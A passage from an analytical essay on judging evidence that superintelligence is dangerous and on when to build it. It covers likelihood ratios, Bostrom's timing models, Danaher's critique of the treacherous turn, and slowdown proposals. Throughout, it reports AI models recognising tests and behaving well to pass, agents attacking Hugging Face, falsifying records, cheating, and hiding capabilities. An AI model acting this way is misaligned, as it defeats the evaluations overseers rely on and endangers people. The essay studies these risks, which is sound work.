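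A good test result is weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous system would also have produced it. Suppose a benign system passes a test 95 percent of the time. Suppose also that a dangerous system passes 30 percent of the time if it does not recognise the test, and always passes if it recognises it and behaves well in order to pass. The table shows how a pass changes a 20 percent prior.

| Chance that a dangerous system recognises the test and plays along | Likelihood ratio of a pass | New probability of danger |
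|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.32 | 7 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.68 | 15 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.98 | Just under 20 percent |

The test in the last row is almost worthless. AISI's 96 percent does not belong in the first column, because a model may suspect it is being tested without behaving differently. To find out whether suspicion affects behavior, researchers have to vary the suspicion and compare how the model behaves. Anthropic did something similar when it questioned Mythos 5 about its incident. The model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

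A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make a bad result weaker evidence of how it would behave in reality. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Similarly, shooting everybody in a video game doesn't make someone a likely murderer. This excuse is weaker for the real incidents, because Mythos 5 mostly carried on as the evidence grew that its surroundings were real.

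### Whether behaviour carries over to superintelligence

Even a perfect test of today's models would not show whether a much more capable system would behave the same way. Such a system might better understand what people want and so make fewer mistakes from misreading a situation. It might also notice opportunities that weaker models miss. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has generally decreased across the models it has released, but also that monitoring models and discouraging cheating during training become harder as models advance.

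Doubt about whether the behaviour of existing systems carries over to superintelligence moves every likelihood ratio towards 1. Suppose that if behaviour carries over, a finding would appear in 60 percent of dangerous worlds and 20 percent of benign ones, and that if it does not, the finding would appear in 30 percent of both. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that behaviour carries over should expect the finding in 37.5 percent of dangerous worlds and 27.5 percent of benign ones. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.4, so the finding raises a 20 percent prior probability of danger to about 25 percent instead of 43 percent.

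The same standard applies to both sides. A critic who says reckless prototypes are no evidence about superintelligence cannot also cite GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate as a reason to trust superintelligence.

### Danaher's objection

Bostrom used the term *treacherous turn* for an AI system behaving well while it is weak, then turning against people once they can no longer stop it. He was answering critics who wanted to keep an AI in an isolated, simulated environment and release it only after it had behaved well many times. He replied that a clever system with hostile aims would behave well to get out, and might even fail difficult tests on purpose to hide its abilities.

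In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compares this reply to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Atheists often cite seemingly pointless suffering, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists answer that people should not expect to understand God's reasons, so suffering that seems pointless may not be. Bostrom also appeals to a superior mind whose plans people cannot see, but he does so to explain away apparent good instead of apparent evil.

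Most people who came across a child bleeding in the woods would help at once, but a consistent sceptical theist would have to wonder whether the suffering serves some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn raises similar doubts. If an AI can hide its intelligence, then for all anyone knew in 2015, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was already doing so and waiting for a chance to act.

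Danaher sees two ways to respond. One is to call this absurd and abandon or revise the idea of a treacherous turn, which would restore confidence in careful testing. The other is to accept it, in which case people should shut down AI research and hope that no system has already passed the threshold. He does not deny that AI could be dangerous, but he objects that people in this debate give bare possibilities great practical weight without a clear standard for when they should.

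The table above gives part of an answer. The possibility of deception makes good behaviour weaker evidence, but good behaviour is worthless as evidence only if a dangerous system would be just as likely as a benign one to pass the test. Nobody has good reason to be sure that this is true of every test. Deception must also be probable, not just possible, to weaken a result much, which gives Danaher the kind of standard he asks for.

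Nobody can cite the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems are dangerous and also dismiss every good test result as deception. Each test ends in either good or bad behaviour, so if dangerous and benign systems behave well equally often, they also behave badly equally often, and bad behaviour is no evidence of danger. One kind of result can still be much stronger evidence than the other. If a dangerous system misbehaves in 6 percent of tests and a benign one in 2 percent, one bad result raises the probability that a system is dangerous from 20 percent to 43 percent, while one good result lowers it from 20 percent to about 19 percent.

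Danaher also likens the treacherous turn to David Hume's point that past sunrises cannot prove the sun will rise tomorrow. People rightly ignore Hume's doubt in daily life. But sunrises don't depend on whether anyone is watching, whereas a restaurant has an obvious reason to clean its kitchen on the day of an announced inspection. Suspicion is reasonable towards systems that can recognise a test and gain by passing it, and there was little reason to think Watson could do either.

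People can also investigate an AI in ways they cannot investigate God. They can restart it from the middle of a task, change what it sees and examine its internal workings, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. But Bostrom expected a sufficiently clever system to disguise its thoughts as well. This objection gets stronger as systems improve, and it is a good reason to worry about AISI's finding that monitoring is becoming harder.

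When Danaher was writing, an AI that falsified its own records was a thought experiment. OpenAI's agents have since tried it, and Greenblatt describes the falsifications investigators saw as easy to notice. AI deception may therefore be crude before it becomes skilful, which would give people time to study it. But investigators may have missed more skilful attempts.

### Adding up the evidence

Someone who wants a single figure can assign each finding a likelihood ratio that allows for the limits described above, then update on the findings one at a time. The ratios in this example are judgments rather than measurements.

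| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, starting from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 2 | 33 percent |
| Similar incidents at Anthropic and AISI, given the first | 1.3 | 39 percent |
| Harmful actions fall from 80 to 30 percent in newer models | 0.8 | 34 percent |
| Some leading models hardly ever cheat | 0.9 | 32 percent |
| No unprompted sabotage in AISI's tests | 0.8 | 27 percent |

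The combined ratio is about 1.5. It would raise a prior of 2 percent to 3 percent, 10 percent to 14 percent, and 49 percent to 59 percent. In the earlier example with a high state risk, the slow path was safer above a threshold of about 53 percent, which only the last result passes. Someone who starts at 2 percent would need a combined ratio of about 55 to reach that threshold, and nothing that happened in 2026 comes close to that.

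### Findings that would change the estimate

Better evidence will depend partly on finding out why models misbehave. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents and investigate the most serious ones to learn what motives were behind them and how training and working conditions produced those motives. A reckless attempt to finish a task and a first step in a longer plan can look identical from outside, but they should change our beliefs about superintelligence by very different amounts.

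It also helps to decide in advance which results would count in which direction. These findings would lower the probability that superintelligence is dangerous:

- Models behave well in ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test, and go on doing so through several generations of rising capability.
- Developers find the cause of a fault such as biased reasoning, and their correction still works in stronger models and unfamiliar situations.
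- Inspection tools that reliably catch faults planted on purpose find none in the models companies release.
- Agents that have an easy and apparently undetectable way to cheat report it instead of using it.

These would raise it:

- Models behave well when they suspect a test, and worse in matched cases when they do not.
- Investigators find agents pursuing aims that no task gave them, such as avoiding shutdown or keeping secret access for later.
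- Retraining removes a kind of bad behaviour from tests but not from real use.
- Released models attack outsiders while doing ordinary work, with no impossible hacking task to explain it.

A long period without incidents would be harder to interpret. It would be good evidence that models have become safer if monitoring had improved in the meantime. But AISI fears that monitoring may get worse, in which case incidents could be going undetected.

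## Weigh the cost of delay against the cost of haste

Someone who puts the probability that superintelligence is dangerous at 27 percent can't decide whether to slow down from that number alone, because the decision also depends on how much harm and how much good a delay would do.

Counting deaths gives a rough way to compare delay with haste. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If a benign superintelligence would prevent half of them, a two-year delay would lose 62 million lives. A catastrophe that kills everyone would lose eight billion. If the delay makes a dangerous system 20 percentage points less likely to cause that catastrophe, as in the earlier examples, it saves more lives than it loses whenever the probability of danger is above about 4 percent. If the delay helps by only 1 point, the probability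 of danger has to be above about 78 percent. Whether to slow down therefore depends on how much the delay would help as well as on how likely danger is.

### Now or never

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person can avoid that danger by not playing, whereas people who refuse superintelligence will still die of other causes.

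His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

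which means when *x* is below about 97 percent.

That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent. The limit also depends on everyone getting the treatment. A critic in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagines that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires get it. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, which is not worth any serious risk.

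The 97 percent figure counts only the risk of death, so it leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and concludes that the tolerable chance of building such a system could be higher still. This follows only if life under it would be worth living. Another forum critic thinks a near miss at alignment could leave large numbers of people in servitude they could not escape, which might be worse than death.

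A third critic points out that the model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a deal that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find that deal monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology develop. Both replies are fair, but they mean the 97 percent figure has little bearing on policy, particularly as people can also choose to launch later.

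### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model adds that choice. Let *p* be the chance that launching today kills everyone, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that chance, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. Waiting pays as long as

*r* × *p* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

The left side is the risk that research removes in a year. The right side is the chance that a person dies during that year and so misses a launch that would have worked, minus a small amount for the ordinary life people enjoy while they wait.

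If the risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is 0.105. The left side is then 2.1 percent and the right side 1.9 percent, so waiting is only just worthwhile. The two sides become equal after about 8 months, when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent and it is time to launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. Both waits agree with the table in Bostrom's paper. If the risk starts at 5 percent, it is best to launch at once.

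The level of risk at which to stop waiting depends on how quickly research reduces it. If the risk halves every year, waiting is worthwhile until only about 3 percent is left. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, waiting stops being worthwhile at 69 percent, because too many people would die before research achieved much.

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. These are his results when the risk falls by 10 percent a year:

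| Assumptions | Best wait from a 20 percent risk | Best wait from a 50 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People value each future year 3 percent less than the year before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life is twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, and each extra year adds a little less to the value of a life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

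The prospect of a better life after superintelligence favours haste, but an appendix to *Optimal timing for superintelligence* shows that even an infinitely good life would not always justify launching immediately. With the 3 percent discount and the same research, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34 percent, because research raises the chance of success more quickly than deaths and discounting reduce the value of that success.

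### Too many deaths in the model

An average of 40 remaining years is realistic, but the model's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high. It would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8 percent a year. The model greatly overstates deaths in the first years of a delay because it spreads the risk of death evenly over time, when most people alive today are young enough that they are unlikely to die soon.

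This doesn't affect the now-or-never choice, which depends on how many years people have left. But whether to wait one more year depends on how many people will die in that year. Putting an annual death rate of 0.8 percent into Bostrom's formula, a calculation not in his paper, lengthens the wait of 8 months to about 11 years and the wait of 9.4 years to about 20. The stopping point falls from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens the waits somewhat. At 1 percent a year, for example, the wait of 11 years becomes 9.

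The correction has less effect if life after the launch is much better. Under the assumptions in the third row of the table, it lengthens the wait from zero to a little over two years for a 20 percent risk, and from 6.7 years to about 11 for a 50 percent risk.

An average also hides conflicts of interest. Someone with a 5 percent chance of dying each year, as many people in their eighties have, would gain from an immediate launch even at a 20 percent risk. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to bring, so they lose almost nothing by waiting for now. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable. If policymakers give extra weight to those who are worse off, as many philosophers think they should, the best launch date comes earlier.

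### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom also models the possibility that safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls by 5 percent a year for the five years before the system exists. It then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that. The risk roughly halves in the first 16 months after the system is finished, then falls by less than a quarter over the next five years.

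Bostrom's strategy is therefore to build the system quickly, then pause before releasing it widely. In this scenario, the best pause is about 9 months if the initial risk is 20 percent, 16 months if it is 50 percent, and 5 years if it is 95 percent.

If people could also skip the five years of earlier research, then at an initial risk of 20 percent they would do best to build the system immediately and pause for 16 months, which would leave a risk of about 10 percent. But if they hurried and then failed to pause, the risk would be 20 percent, compared with about 15 percent if they did the five years of research and didn't pause. Hurrying therefore depends on the pause happening, which is a poor bet in a close race. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, so a developer that stopped for 16 months would probably lose its lead well before the pause ended.

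The model also assumes that a system can't cause a catastrophe until somebody launches it. This is doubtful for agents with internet access, because the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

How long a pause should last also depends on how dangerous it is to wait. The pause should be shorter if nearly superintelligent systems make it easier to build biological weapons or start wars, and it can be much longer if medicine makes waiting safer. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them could expect to live to see it. A forum critic complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it would change his conclusions. Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far,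 and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late.

### Letting tests decide

Bostrom's last model drops the assumption that people know how large the risk is. When the system first exists, the chance that it would kill everyone is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and people consider all seven equally likely. They run a test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

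By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 percent to 40. Safer systems are more likely to pass, so a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. People do best to launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures, rather than fix a launch date in advance.

In the model, testing always improves the expected outcome, but it does not always make the launch safer. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because passed tests make further waiting look unnecessary.

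These results depend on an average initial risk of 50 percent, which is much higher than most surveyed researchers would accept. They also assume that dangerous systems don't pass tests by recognising them and behaving well. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge act on the results.

### Existing people and future people

All these models count only people alive today, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. They ignore the loss of everyone who would have been born if humanity had survived. Bostrom focused on those future people in earlier work, and his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* showed that counting them can justify very long delays.

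Even a modest concern for future generations changes the results. A forum commenter reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for their sake. With a 20 percent risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. People's remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to about 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the best wait is at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table.

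At the other extreme, someone who cares only about whether humanity survives can follow the earlier rule of waiting as long as research removes more risk than the wait adds. Suppose waiting adds 0.1 percent risk a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and superintelligence would end that risk. If launching superintelligence now carries a 20 percent risk, and research cuts that by a tenth each year, the wait should last about 29 years. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly finds that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that it is rational for selfish actors to accept more. Binder worried that sharing safety techniques could therefore encourage such actors to launch, and so would not always reduce the danger.

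Bostrom's critics focus on whom he counts and what he assumes they want. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that, besides years of healthy life, ordinary people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that although concern for children favours waiting, people also have ageing parents, which is a reason to hurry, and that AI could help people understand the world better. He agreed that wanting the world to survive belongs in an analysis he had not yet done.

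Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, called it sociopathic to base society's decisions on such a view. He argued that if earlier generations had adopted it, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably died out. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the view as a complete guide, but thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others. He also noted that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in later millennia. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but denied that they don't care at all. He said almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they lived out happy lives. I find this convincing, and in the rerun of Bostrom's model, even limited concern for future generations is enough to change the answer.

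Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of publishing a case for speed while keeping the option of saying that he only worked out what one perspective implies. Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't address consent. He wants a solid majority to agree to superintelligence, but not every person on Earth, since that requirement would amount to a ban. Bostrom's analogy to heart surgery has a serious gap here, because a heart patient chooses the operation, whereas a company that launches a superintelligence puts everyone at risk. But people who die waiting for a cure may not have agreed to the delay either, so a fair vote would have to cover the risks of launching and of waiting.

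It is also unclear how much people want very long lives. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over as evidence that old people still value extra life. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study does support this, but people unwilling to give up more than a month might also refuse to gamble all their remaining years.

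Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as general support for acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced the paper's abstract, which opens with the surgery comparison but also includes the person-affecting view and a warning about badly designed pauses.

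### Barnett's case for acceleration

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, supports the focus on people alive today. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he objects that if more than 10²³ potential future people each count for something, eight billion living people count for almost nothing in comparison. He also thinks nobody can predict a policy's effects over millions of years, so its effects on medicine and prosperity in the coming decades are a better guide.

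Barnett has another reason to set aside the astronomical numbers. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that did so would probably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. He would still consider this an absolute disaster for the eight billion people who died, but he does not think it would destroy the long-run future. The argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks a civilisation of AIs would be about as valuable as a human one.

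He would accept a one-year delay that made extinction ten percentage points less likely, but not a ten-year delay that made it one point less likely. Both judgments fit the arithmetic. If superintelligence could prevent every death, a year of delay would mean losing about 0.8 percent of the people alive, so it roughly breaks even when it lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.8 points. If a year of delay cuts the risk by a tenth, it is well worthwhile when the risk is 20 percent, a drop of 2 points, but not when the risk is 5 percent, a drop of only half a point.

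Barnett says his case depends largely on the risk being low, and he doubts that delay would lower it much. Cars, aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and he expects the same of AI. This is a good argument against stopping all use of AI while researchers think, but a weaker one against slowing the growth of capabilities, because slower growth would leave more time to find and fix faults.

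Barnett also compares a government that blocks medical progress to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. Another commenter replied that failing to provide a future treatment is not the same as harming someone, since nobody can sue a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure. This distinction may affect who is to blame, but it doesn't change how many people die.

### Growth against extinction

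The economist Charles Jones, whose "Russian roulette" model came up earlier, studied a similar choice in his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. A planner decides how long to use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

An example of this kind of model shows why. Let AI raise consumption by 10 percent a year and carry a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The planner should stop once people value a year of life at ten times what they consume in a year, because the 1 percent risk then costs as much as the 10 percent growth is worth. If people start out valuing a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, the stopping time depends on γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

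- With γ at 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction.
- With γ at 2, the planner stops after about four and a half years, at a risk of about 4 percent.

Empirical work on how people value money cannot easily rule out either value, so economic growth alone doesn't settle how much risk to accept. Bostrom reports that Jones's planner tolerates much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Someone already rich gains little from a second house but may gain a great deal from another decade of health. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on longer lives than on greater wealth.

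### What people can undo

People can usually end a delay but cannot undo a catastrophe, although deaths during the delay are also permanent. Waiting therefore has an extra benefit, called *option value*, if people expect to learn something that could change their decision.

For example, suppose superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if development is rushed, or 30 percent after ten years of extra work. Suppose also that 0.8 percent of the people alive die each year from other causes. Launching now gives an average person a 90 percent chance of living to enjoy the benefits. Waiting 11 years whether or not the system is dangerous lowers that chance to 86 percent. But if one year of testing would reveal whether the system is dangerous, people could launch a safe one after that year and spend ten more years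 only on a dangerous one, which would raise the chance to 92 percent. If testing would reveal nothing, launching now would be better than waiting.

Option value shrinks if a delay is hard to end. Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. He compares the risk to a swimmer who keeps putting off the plunge into cold water: people may postpone the launch each time the date arrives, and those in charge may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting. His basic model avoids this problem by setting a level of risk at which to launch, which research keeps bringing closer. A government that wants to keep its options open could likewise announce in advance what evidence would end the delay.

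Some kinds of pause are easier to end than others. A leading developer's unilateral pause loses its purpose once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a movement that rejects superintelligence altogether. Bostrom considers a tightly enforced worldwide ban the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

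## Judge a proposal to slow down

Even if some delay would do more good than harm, a particular proposal may not produce that delay. Judging one means asking what it would slow, what people would do with the extra time, what assumptions it relies on until someone shows otherwise, and what rivals would do in the meantime.

The main proposals appeared between August and November 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* listed four rules that the US government could impose. In a September essay, Amodei asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among democracies, and talks with China. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

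### How much Amodei's waiting period slows

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, like the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks. Their job is to check whether a company keeps its promises, including any promise to go slower, but they don't slow anything by themselves. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators without waiting for competitors.

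The proposal slows progress through a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency extend it substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding.

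Häggström finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of models will take AI beyond human control and that all progress stops during each wait, which gives people 84 extra days. The actual delay would be shorter, because the previous model continues doing research during the wait. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did, 14 days with the old model achieve as much as 9.3 days with the new one. Each wait then delays progress by less than five days, and six waits delay it by 28 days. A 90-day wait delays progress by 30 days, and six of them delay it by about six months.

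Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, which gives a standard for judging these numbers. On the assumptions above, the 90-day wait gains a full year only if each new model makes research about three times as fast as the previous one did. The rule therefore has the advantage of slowing a fast takeoff much more than a gradual one, but the 14-day version gains far less than a year in either case.

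Häggström's sum leaves out Anthropic's other steps. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company has postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse. Adding six weeks to the 28 days gives about ten weeks. Amodei agrees with Häggström that the 14-day wait is small, calling it a "first small step" and an experiment. They disagree about whether Anthropic should take a much larger step alone.

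### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project starts with the rule that is easiest to impose and ends with the one it considers best.

| Option | Example | What it slows | What outsiders have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | All frontier training | How companies use their computing power |
| Compute minimums | 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Capability research, which gets the remaining 5 percent | The same, and whether the safety research is published |
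| Older models for research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Self-improvement | Which models do the research |
| Risk ceiling | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | Whatever the assessors find dangerous | The risk itself |

The third option is a stronger form of Amodei's waiting period, about 20 times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt rapid self-improvement could accept it, since they would expect it to slow progress very little. It would also let the public use each model before that model helped build its successor, and it would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit itself.

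Compute minimums have a different weakness. A company restricted to a constant share of its computing power loses the most time early in the takeoff, when the models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have the slowdown come late, when going too fast is most dangerous and the models are capable enough to help with safety research.

The risk ceiling would do this, because the limit would become harder to meet as models became more dangerous. But 1 percent a month is a very high risk. Three companies running that risk for 18 months would produce a cumulative hazard of 0.54, or a 42 percent chance of catastrophe. American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. One percent a month is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, and a catastrophe from AI would affect everyone. The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high".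 It derived the figure by supposing that good safety checks could cut the risk of an AI takeover to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. It adds that even this limit might be extremely hard to meet during a fast takeoff.

The ceiling also depends on estimates that companies would press assessors to lower, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Counting chips is cruder but harder to abuse in either way.

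### Perplexity as a speedometer

OpenAI wants companies to agree on capability thresholds and to pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the thresholds on *perplexity*, a score of how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically assigns a probability of one in ten to the actual next word has a perplexity of 10. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

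Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who calls perplexity a much better measure than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. Publishing the scores also puts a company at some disadvantage, since competitors learn how far it has got.

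Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Companies first pretrain a model to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which favours attempts that score well, to teach it to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. Loss measures only the first stage, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also considers loss easy to game, and expects a cap on it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That could be harmful, because a model trained to get a high score can learn to cheat.

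Ivanov estimated the size of the first problem in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading private models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov does not know whether they do. Companies under a cap would put all their effort into the stages it does not cover, so the real slowdown could easily be smaller.

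Pachocki proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements, so these objections apply mainly to using perplexity alone. A larger problem is that OpenAI's proposal is unfinished. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit that rises only when safeguards improve could be very strict, but nobody can tell whether this one is until it has a number.

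### What people would do with the time

A month of delay lowers the total risk only if that month's safety research reduces risk by more than waiting increases it. The AI Futures Project's first option does badly on this test because it sends all computing power to customers, leaving none for safety research. The group recommends it only as a stopgap.

The second option reserves a quarter of computing power for safety research, but this is hard to enforce because much research advances both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project would avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results. A company that used this quarter for capability research would then fund the work alone and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies may keep their best methods out of work they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real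 systems. The group would therefore start at 5 percent and raise the share if the arrangement worked.

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment and security, and Parekh reports that over 100 more are following. It plans to use the six weeks to protect its models against theft and improve their alignment. These are specific uses of the time, but showing that they were good ones would take evidence about the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outsiders could use the figures on computing power to see whether a slowdown moves resources to safety.

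The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that once automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk, companies would get incentives to move resources either to safety and society's defences or to spreading existing AI more widely. Spreading existing AI brings benefits sooner, but it does much less to make the next system safe.

Slowing down can add risk if safety research achieves nothing. Gan tested this case in his scenario of an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The compute minimums raised the chance by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous model stayed in use for longer. A lag on the models used for research raised it by 16.8 points, because it added time late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous. So the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late is right only if safety research gets better as models improve, or if the danger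 continues after the takeoff. In that case, late research reduces risk by more than the extra exposure adds.

### What each proposal presumes

The strictest proposals would forbid superintelligence until somebody shows that it is safe. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

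State laws make the opposite presumption and let developers keep building more capable models without first proving them safe. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Such laws suit accidents that people survive, because the report of one accident can help prevent the next, but a report would be useless after an irreversible loss of control.

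A prohibition avoids that mistake, but the condition for lifting it must be one that somebody could meet. Scientists could in principle reach "broad scientific consensus" before anyone builds a superintelligence, based on safety cases and inspections of weaker systems. But the statement does not say what evidence would be enough, and a determined minority of scientists might prevent a consensus whatever the evidence. Public support is a different kind of condition because it concerns consent as well as safety.

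Amodei's proposed law mixes the two presumptions. Outside testers could block a release or even internal training, and a model above certain thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety, so the developer would have to supply evidence. The waiting period instead puts the burden on the agency. Unless it steps in, the company may use the new model to build the next one after 60 or 90 days, even if no one has learned anything in that time. Anyone who thinks "dangerous" is the right null hypothesis near superintelligence should care more about the thresholds than about the length of the waiting period.

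OpenAI has moved in the same direction with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, though it acknowledges that the documents cannot yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. Under IFP's plan, automated research is presumed acceptable until it reaches a threshold that careful analysis has identified as dangerous, so the outcome depends on who does the analysis and how early.

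### Gan's two promises

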